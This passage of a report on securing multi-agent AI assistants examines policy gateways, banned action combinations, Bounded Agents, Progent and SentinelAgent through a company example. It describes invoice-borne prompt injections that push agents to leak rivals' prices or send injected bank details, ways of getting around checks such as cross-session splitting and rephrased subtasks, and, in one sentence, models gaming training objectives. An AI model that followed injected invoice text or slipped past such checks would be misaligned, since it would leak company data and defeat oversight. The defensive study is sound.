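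McGuinness's essay series *Mission-Bound OAuth* sets out the OAuth design, maps it onto AAuth, and ends by questioning whether missions belong in OAuth at all.

For Mara's company, extending OAuth makes more sense. The assistant and both sub-agents are already registered with its authorization server, so the registration problem hardly arises. Hardt's argument is much stronger for an agent that must deal with unfamiliar companies, such as a freight firm it discovers while tracing a delivery.

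Extending OAuth still takes considerable work. The authorization server needs a way to derive permissions and a screen where people can approve them, and the accounting and mail systems have to enforce limits that scopes can't express. Moving to AAuth would add signed requests and a person server, although Hardt describes how agents and services could adopt the protocol in stages. With either protocol, somebody still has to decide whether "unpaid" includes the invoice Mara is disputing.

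## Checking calls one by one and in combination

Even under a carefully approved Mission, the mail agent chooses the recipient and wording of each email within its permissions. A policy enforcement point outside the model can check the finished email just before it is sent. The authorization server did not have that email when it issued the token.

### Where the check sits

Engineers often split this work between two components. A policy decision point compares the proposed call with the company's rules, and the enforcement point then passes the call on or blocks it. Surapani and colleagues list six places where a company could put the enforcement point, and each gives it different information:

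| Location | What it can examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | tool names and arguments | the agent may reach the tool by another route |
| In the orchestrator's program | the plan, sub-agents and earlier steps | it works only in that agent framework |
| Around each tool | the exact arguments | it misses side effects inside the tool |
| In a gateway in front of the tools | the call, the token and the resource | it may not know the task or which text influenced the call |
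| At the operating system | files, processes and network connections | it can't judge whether an email suits the task |
| In the mail or accounting system | the operation and the record it affects | it often sees only who holds the credential |

A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to stop a call, while the reverse is true of a check close to the resource. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers of checks.

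If Mara's company could adopt only one, a gateway in front of both systems would be a good choice, provided the assistant's program also sends it a description of the task. The gateway has to be the only route to those systems. If the mail agent holds its own token and can contact the mail system directly, an attacker who controls the agent can bypass the gateway. The company can prevent this by keeping the tokens in the gateway or by having the mail system refuse connections from anywhere else.

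Developers sometimes put the rule in the model's prompt instead, with an instruction such as "always ask before deleting". The model will usually follow it, but the instruction is just text in the prompt, alongside whatever a supplier has written in an invoice. Surapani and colleagues accept that training makes models better at ignoring outsiders' instructions, and they value it as a first filter. But training can't guarantee compliance, and it leaves no record of a policy decision. They add that training rewards a measurable substitute for what developers want, and that models sometimes learn to satisfy the substitute while defeating its purpose. This is a reason to keep the final check outside the model.

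### A blocked email

Suppose a paragraph in the Harbour Metals invoice asks AI agents to send copies of other suppliers' invoices to an outside address. The company's gateway has a rule that agents may send mail only to company addresses during Mara's summary task. The attack then fails as follows:

1. The invoice agent reads the paragraph and includes it in its report.
2. The orchestrator follows it and tells the mail agent to send the copies.
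3. The mail agent's model proposes a `send` call with the outside address and the attachments. Its program passes the call to the gateway.
4. The gateway validates the token. The issuer, audience, expiry and scope are all correct.
5. The gateway compares the recipient with the rule for this task and finds that the address is outside the company.
6. It blocks the call, logs the decision and returns an error that gives the reason.
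7. The mail agent's program adds the error to the prompt, and the model chooses its next step.

An ordinary OBO check would have ended at step 4 and let the email through. At step 7 the agent can still finish Mara's task by sending the summary to the finance director.

*A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* (2026), a blog post that HackerNoon republished, gives a working demonstration of this loop. Cedar is a language for writing access rules, and OpenClaw is an open-source agent. The demonstration adds an enforcement point immediately before OpenClaw runs a tool. The agent itself contains no authorization logic. When the Cedar rules forbid a call, the agent receives the reason and sometimes a hint about what would be allowed.

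A follow-up post, *Beyond Denial* (2026), describes a run in which the agent has to create a file containing "Hello World!". The rules allow writing only in two temporary folders. The agent first tries the protected folder `/etc`, is denied, and then writes the file to `/tmp`.

The follow-up also lets the agent query the rules before it plans. Cedar evaluates them with the agent and the type of action filled in but the file path left open, which leaves a condition on the path. In this case, the path must be in one of the two temporary folders. The program puts that condition in the model's prompt, and the agent chooses `/tmp` on its first try. The enforcement point still checks the actual call, so it blocks any call that violates the condition.

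*Delegation as Data* (2026) extends the demonstration to sub-agents. Each delegation is a data record that the rules refer to, so the rules themselves stay the same. In Mara's company, an administrator could write one rule that limits every sub-agent to what its record lists. The assistant's program could then add a record for each subtask without changing the rules.

These posts show that the method works with existing software, but their rules are deliberately simple and they include no measurements. Companies can already get a similar check as a product feature. *Cedar Authorization* in Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, evaluates Cedar rules before each tool call, denies any call that no rule permits, and returns the reason to the agent.

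Explaining denials can help an attacker find the boundaries of what is allowed. Muruaga assumes an attacker who searches for these boundaries by observing which calls succeed and which fail, and a detailed hint makes that search quicker. Explaining denials is probably still worthwhile for Mara's company, since an honest agent gets stuck without feedback, but the rules then have to be strong enough to withstand an attacker who knows them.

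### Two permitted calls that leak data together

The rule about company addresses doesn't suit every task. When Mara asks the assistant to tell 60 suppliers their payment dates, the mail agent has to write to outside addresses. Suppose the Harbour Metals invoice now contains a request for "a comparison with the prices of your other suppliers". The invoice agent reads all the invoices and the mail agent writes to Harbour Metals, as their tasks require, but the email includes the rivals' prices.

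The accounting system receives only permitted reads, and the mail system receives only a permitted email. Neither can detect the leak because it doesn't receive the other's calls. An enforcement point on each agent would also miss it, because one agent read the prices and another sent them. The company needs one component that follows the whole task and keeps a record of what has already happened.

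A simple response is to ban the combination. Once any agent in the task has read an invoice, the gateway refuses every email to an outsider. A more precise response, called information-flow control, is to track where data came from and block an email only if it contains data that its recipient shouldn't have. The two methods treat these emails to Harbour Metals differently:

| Email to Harbour Metals | Ban on reading invoices and then writing to outsiders | Tracking of data |
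|---|---|---|
| Rivals' prices | blocked | blocked |
| The payment date for its own invoice | blocked | allowed, if the rules let a supplier see its own data |
| A notice that the office is closed on Friday | blocked | allowed, if the tracker can show that it contains no invoice data |

The ban is easy to enforce, because the gateway needs only a list of the kinds of action taken so far. But the ban would stop Mara's task. Tracking would let the task go ahead, but only if the invoices aren't all put in one model's prompt.

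Some systems avoid this mixing by changing how the agent works. Surapani and colleagues describe CaMeL, which derives the steps from the user's request alone and runs them in a special interpreter, so text in an invoice can't change which steps run. For Mara's task, these steps could copy each payment date straight into a fixed email without showing the other invoices to the model that writes it. But developers have to rebuild the agent around this design, which handles tasks with unpredictable steps less well.

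Surapani and colleagues suggest a rule between the two methods. An agent that has read untrusted text loses its right to write or send until somebody reauthorises it. This would put the payment notices on hold but not prohibit them.

Neither method easily catches a conclusion that the agent draws from several harmless facts. Suppose the invoices show payments to a law firm that handles company mergers, and Mara's calendar shows repeated visits to a competitor. A summary combining the two could reveal a planned takeover to a reader who has access to both sources but has never compared them. Surapani and colleagues say that existing mechanisms meet the requirement to limit this kind of accumulation less well than any other requirement. None of the ten families of mechanisms they reviewed meets it more than partially.

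### How Bounded Agents limits a chain of agents

Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (August 2026) combines bans on pairs of actions with limits on delegation. A gateway outside the model keeps one record for the whole session, covering the user, the orchestrator and every sub-agent.

Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions that the company prohibits (X). When one agent delegates to another, the gateway combines the delegating agent's scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

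S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The permissions intersect, so only those in both scopes survive. The prohibitions add up. For Mara's mail agent, the result might be:

| | Assistant's scope | Mail agent's role | Mail agent in this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | invoices, company mailboxes | all mailboxes | company mailboxes |
| Actions | read, send internally | draft, send internally, send externally | send internally |
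| Data | public, confidential | public, confidential, personal | public, confidential |
| Banned pairs | read and send externally | read and delete | both pairs |

The gateway does this calculation itself, so a manipulated orchestrator can't pass on more than it has.

Muruaga also gives each session a budget with six limits: the length of the delegation chain, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of different business areas, and computing cost. The potential damage, or blast radius, depends on a score between 0 and 1 for each resource. By default the score is:

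blast(r) = 0.4 × reach + 0.4 × irreversibility + 0.2 × sensitivity

In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40 and an external email 0.78. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and the score fits into what remains of its budget. For agent i in the chain:

BRᵢ = {r in Rᵢ : blast(r) ≤ ceilingᵢ − usedᵢ}

The blast-radius theorem states that BRᵢ ⊆ BRᵢ₋₁, so no agent can reach more than the agent that delegated to it. This follows from the rules, which allow resources to be removed from the scope but not added. The ceiling also can't rise from one agent to the next, and each agent's usage count starts at the amount its predecessor has already used, so the remaining budget can't grow.

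Suppose the assistant has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.1. It has 0.9 left, enough for an external email. Muruaga's default multiplies the ceiling by 0.7 at each hop, so the mail agent has a ceiling of 0.7 and 0.6 left. It can still use the shared document, but it can't send an external email.

The theorem depends on three assumptions: scopes never widen, every agent inherits the amount of budget already used, and all agents use the same score for the same resource. The theorem could fail if each sub-agent started with an unused budget. It also allows the blast radius to stay the same at every hop. It compares an agent only with the one before it in the chain, so it doesn't limit what ten sub-agents of the same orchestrator could do together.

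### Banned combinations and the six checks

A second theorem covers combinations of calls. The gateway records which types of action a session has included and blocks any call that would complete a pair on the banned list. If every outcome the company wants to prevent requires at least one banned pair, no series of permitted calls can produce any of those outcomes.

This works only if the list is complete, the list doesn't change during the session, and the gateway processes calls one at a time. If the invoice agent's read and the mail agent's email arrived together, and the gateway checked each against a history that didn't yet include the other, both could pass.

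Checking only pairs of actions can miss an indirect route. An agent could read an invoice, write its contents to a shared folder and then send a colleague a message about the folder. The company may want to allow each pair of these actions but ban all three in that order. Muruaga's system therefore also lets the company ban ordered sequences of three or more actions, even when harmless steps come in between.

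The system can lift the ban on a pair of actions for the session if the task declared at the start explicitly authorises both. Mara's task requires reading invoices and writing to outsiders, so the ban would block her payment notices. Lifting it would let them go out, but would also allow the email with the rivals' prices unless a longer banned sequence or a limit on the email's contents stops it.

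Before each call, the gateway runs six checks, and the call must pass them all:

| Check | What it requires | A call in Mara's company that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | the caller is a verified party in the chain | an unregistered agent asks for invoices |
| Scope | the call is in scope, completes no banned combination and fits the budget | the mail agent writes to an outsider after another agent has read invoices |
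| Context | the call belongs to this task, policy version and set of parameters | an agent reuses yesterday's permission |
| Approval | a high-impact call has a valid approval | an agent pays a bill that nobody has approved |
| Evidence | the system can record the call before it happens | any call while the audit log is unavailable |
| Intent | the call fits the task declared at the start | an agent deletes a file during an invoice summary |

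To check calls against the declared intent, the gateway compares them with lists of permitted resources and actions, and with a list of prohibited resources that overrides everything else. The declared intent also includes a sentence about the goal, but the gateway doesn't interpret it. Whoever starts the session supplies the lists, and the model can't change them. A company can at first only log calls that don't fit, then start blocking them once the lists are reliable. A session without declared intent gets only the first five checks.

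### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, Muruaga assumed that the attacker already controls the model and tested 609 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted attacks.

Two other benchmarks, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench (ASB), supplied fixed cases that didn't require running a model. These cases tested whether the rules would block the attacker's tool after the earlier steps.

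| Benchmark and type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: exfiltration (sending data or money out) | 75–100%, depending on the task area | 0% |
| AgentDojo: destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo: manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| InjecAgent: data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent: harm from a single action | 100% | 60.4% |
| ASB: disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
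| ASB: stealthy attacks | 100% | 30.0% |

The banned combinations provided most of the protection against exfiltration, and the intent check provided most of it against destruction and manipulation. In AgentDojo, 18 attacks still succeeded. In 14 of them, the attacker wanted the same type of action as the user, such as creating a calendar event during a task that also involved writing to the calendar. The other four deleted files, and they succeeded because the list of banned combinations for office tasks didn't include reading followed by deleting.

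The 60.4% result for single actions is the clearest limit of the method, because when one permitted call does the damage, there is no combination to ban. Muruaga leaves checking the contents of individual calls to other tools, so a payment to the wrong account can go through if payments are part of the task.

The protection also depends heavily on the rules being complete. When Muruaga removed one banned pair from the InjecAgent rules, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. Part of the 30% in ASB's stealthy category had a similar cause. The classifier mislabelled two data-export tools as "write" tools, so the ban on reading and then sending externally didn't apply to them.

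Muruaga also ran a simplified simulation of data tracking on the fixed cases. It allowed 1.7% of the data thefts on InjecAgent, where banned pairs allowed none, and 60% of both kinds of attack on ASB. The comparison is unfair to tracking, as Muruaga partly acknowledges, because the simulation recorded only the highest sensitivity level so far and didn't follow individual pieces of data.

Across 949 combinations of task and attack, agents completed fewer user tasks with the gateway in place. The completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every call that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those calls. Banking had the largest drop under the strict setting, from 68.8% to 50.0%. The 8.6-point figure is optimistic for a real company, where people may be away or refuse a legitimate request. Excluding network delays, 99% of the checks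 took at most about a quarter of a millisecond.

### Rules, sessions and a single author

Someone has to write the banned combinations by hand. In Muruaga's procedure, every tool is first sorted into an action type. The security team then lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, works out which actions each outcome needs, and checks that a rule covers each one. The office tasks in AgentDojo needed seven banned pairs and eight longer sequences for 32 tools, which is manageable. The number of rules grows with the number of unwanted outcomes, not the number of tools.

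But a coverage score of 100% means only that the rules cover the outcomes on the team's own list. If nobody at Mara's company thought of a supplier asking for its rivals' prices, no rule will stop that request. The tests also don't show how well a team would handle attacks it hadn't seen, because Muruaga adjusted the rules for each area to fix software faults and unworkable policies before the final runs on the same public benchmarks.

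The memory of past actions also ends with the session. Suppose the assistant reads the invoices on Monday and saves a price comparison in its notes. On Tuesday, in a new session, it opens the notes and emails them to Harbour Metals. If opening notes doesn't count as reading invoices, the gateway finds no banned pair. In Muruaga's own tests, 23 of 24 attack variants designed to get around the checks failed, and the one that succeeded split the reading and sending between sessions. To close this gap, the company would need labels that stay attached to saved data.

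Muruaga alone wrote the design, the rules and these 24 attack variants. The code and most of the data are public, so others can repeat the work, but the attacks need an outside team and the proofs haven't been through a proof checker. The evidence for delegation is more limited than for banned combinations. It consists of 99 scripted chains of two to eight hops, all of which gave the expected result.

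### Progent's rules for tools and arguments

Progent is more precise about individual calls, because its rules cover a tool's arguments as well as its type. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use a language model to turn the user's request into such rules. For Mara's summary, they might be:

```text
allow read_invoices when status == "unpaid"
allow send_mail when to == "finance-director"
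```

A program, not the model, compares every call with the rules and blocks anything that no rule allows. When a call is blocked, the agent gets an error message with the reason and a reminder of the original task.

An agent often finds information mid-task that should change the rules. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by email, and the tools it needs depend on what the list says. After a tool call, a language model therefore decides whether the rules may need an update, without seeing the tool's result, which could contain an attack. If it decides that they may, it reads the result and proposes new rules.

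Progent then passes the proposal to an SMT solver, a program that can decide whether a set of logical conditions has a solution. Let A(P) be the set of calls that the current rules P allow. The solver searches for a call that the new rules P′ would allow but P would not. If no such call exists, then A(P′) ⊆ A(P), and Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise, the update needs approval, even if the new rules are stricter in other ways.

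If the assistant looked up the finance director's address and limited `send_mail` to it, that would be a narrowing. Adding `send_mail` to an outside address would be an expansion, regardless of which text prompted it. The solver can't distinguish legitimate expansions from malicious ones, but it ensures that neither kind happens silently.

Narrowing the rules can also do harm, although Shi and colleagues treat it as safe. If the rules allow mail to several coworkers, false information in a document could lead the model to remove every recipient except the wrong one. The solver would accept this change because the new rules allow fewer calls than the old ones.

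With GPT-4o as both the agent and the author of the rules, only 1.0% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against Progent, compared with 39.9% against an unprotected agent. On ASB, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In these tests, the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore reflects the quality of the rules that the model wrote, and says little about the value of the approval step. Shi and colleagues tested other settings separately:

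| Setting on AgentDojo | Result |
|---|---|
| Rules from the user's request only, with no updates | 2.5% of attacks succeeded |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% succeeded |
| Updates, with every expansion refused | fewer attacks succeeded than with automatic approval |
| A careful person reviews the first rules and every expansion | 0% succeeded |

Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a person would have had few to review. The 0% figure depends on a reviewer who notices a malicious address and never gives an agent unlimited access to a sensitive tool.

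These figures aren't comparable with Muruaga's, because the model in Shi and colleagues' tests could ignore the planted text, and often did, while Muruaga inserted the attacker's call regardless. But Muruaga also ran an earlier version of Progent, with rules written by hand, under the same conditions as *Bounded Agents*. Both blocked every attack in the areas tested and completed similar shares of the users' tasks.

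*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) criticised Progent because a planted instruction in a tool's result could lead it to relax its own rules. Progent's May 2026 version added the solver, which answers this criticism as long as somebody reviews the expansions. The paper also objects that people make mistakes when they write rules and that Progent doesn't protect an agent's text, and both objections still stand. For example, a false total in the summary would pass because the rule for `send_mail` covers the recipient but not the total.

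Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop attacks that need only the permissions of the task. They left two such attacks, which persuade a travel agent to choose a different but genuine hotel, out of their AgentDojo tests. An ambiguous request can also produce rules that are too broad from the start.

### SentinelAgent's comparison of intentions

Progent translates a request into rules once and then applies those rules. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) keeps the user's original wording throughout a chain of agents and compares each new subtask with it. The system is meant for US federal agencies, where one agency's agent may hand a citizen's case to another agency's agent.

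When one agent delegates to another, a central service checks the description of the subtask in three steps:

1. It searches for suspicious words, such as "exfiltrate".
2. A small language-inference model, which judges whether one sentence contradicts another, compares the subtask with the original request.
3. If the model reports a contradiction, but the description contains ordinary working words such as "verify" or "calculate" and nothing suspicious, the service accepts it anyway.

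The last step exists because the model often misclassifies a change of topic as a contradiction. The step also makes it easy for an attacker to bypass the model. A subtask described as "verify our prices with partner firms" could be a routine check or the start of a leak.

SentinelAgent has two stricter controls. A list attached to the token names the exact API operations an agent may call, and another list names the output types it may return. Patil tested the three controls on 516 scenarios, including 150 attacks. Together, the controls caught every attack and blocked no legitimate step.

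The list of operations and the list of output types reached that same result without the intent check. Patil also built both the defence and the benchmark, and at least one control could catch each category of attack in the benchmark. Patil acknowledges this and reports further tests, including 45 attacks that used other strategies, such as altered web paths. All 45 failed. The perfect score is evidence that the lists work as intended, but not that the system can identify intentions.

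The intent check caught only 13% of the subtasks that attackers had carefully rephrased. Training the inference model on 190 examples from government work raised its detection of malicious subtasks from 1.7% to 88.3%, but the test examples were similar to the training examples. Patil doubts that any fixed procedure could solve this problem for ordinary language. For example, "Compile veteran outreach data for partner organizations" could describe either community support or a sale of data to insurers.

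An attack also succeeds if it uses a permitted operation, returns a permitted type of output and has an innocent description. In Mara's company, a report with a false amount would still have the type "invoice summary".

| | Bounded Agents | Progent | SentinelAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form in which it stores the user's intent | lists of resources and types of action | rules on tools and their arguments | the user's own words |
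| Source of that intent | whoever starts the session | a language model, from the request | the request itself |
| When it can change | not during the session | during the task, with approval for expansions | not along the chain |
| Typical error | accepts a harmful action of the right type | accepts a rule that is too broad | accepts a harmless-sounding description |
| Banned combinations | yes | no | no |

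For routine tasks such as Mara's summary, rules on arguments are the most useful of the three, because a program can check them exactly and Mara can read them. The company could add Muruaga's banned combinations for the few leaks it fears most. *SentinelAgent*'s comparison of wording is too easy to evade to be the sole basis for a decision, but it could flag odd subtasks for a person to review.

### Approval for one exact action

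None of the three would reliably stop the injected email about Harbour Metals' bank details, because Mara's task permits both the recipient, the finance director, and the type of action. The company could require a person to confirm every message about new bank details. Each confirmation has to apply to only one message, or the agent could obtain it for one email and use it for another.

Muruaga's approval check works this way. The system scores each call by how irreversible it is, how much it could affect and how sensitive the data is. Above a set threshold, it requires an approval, as follows:

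1. The gateway holds the email and shows Mara what the mail agent wants to send.
2. If she agrees, an approval service computes a SHA-256 hash of the action, the recipient and all other parameters. It stores the hash in an approval that works once, in this session, until a set time.
3. When the mail agent makes the call, the gateway computes the hash again from the actual email.
4. If the two hashes match, the gateway uses up the approval and lets the email through.

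Changing the account from "ending 402" to any other number would produce a different hash, and the gateway would refuse the email. In Muruaga's tests, attempts to use an approval with different parameters, after it had expired, or a second time all failed. The gateway would also refuse the email if an honest agent improved the wording after Mara had agreed, so the program has to finalize the text before asking her.

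*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a related design, SUDP, in which a separate custodian keeps the credentials so that the agent never holds them. The custodian checks the user's approval against a standard description of the operation and carries out the matching operation itself.

The hash covers only the parameters, and a parameter can be a name that later refers to something else. If Mara approves an email with the attachment `summary.pdf` and another agent then replaces that file, the name in the call stays the same, so the hash still matches. The approval should therefore include a hash of the file's contents. The same problem arises if somebody redirects the address `finance-director`. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* mentions a system called ZTAC that identifies the actual object before the decision and checks that the operation reaches that same object when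 it runs.

The information Mara sees matters as much as the hash. Surapani and colleagues want the request to show the operation, its destination and arguments, the kind of data involved and the sources that influenced it. They would also let her edit or narrow the action instead of only accepting or refusing it. For the injected email, it would be most useful to tell her that the new bank details came from the supplier's invoice. The gateway can show this only if the assistant's program has tracked where the text came from.

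The threshold has to be high because people approve more carelessly as requests pile up. Muruaga suggests setting it so that fewer than 15% of actions need approval and fewer than 1% of those that should need it go through without it. In a turn with hundreds of tool calls, 15% would still be dozens of requests, too many for Mara to read.

Even a careful reading of the exact text wouldn't stop the withdrawn email, because Mara approved it at 09:10. The message is unchanged at 09:25, so the hash still matches, and the gateway will send the email unless the approval has expired or her 09:20 instruction has cancelled it.
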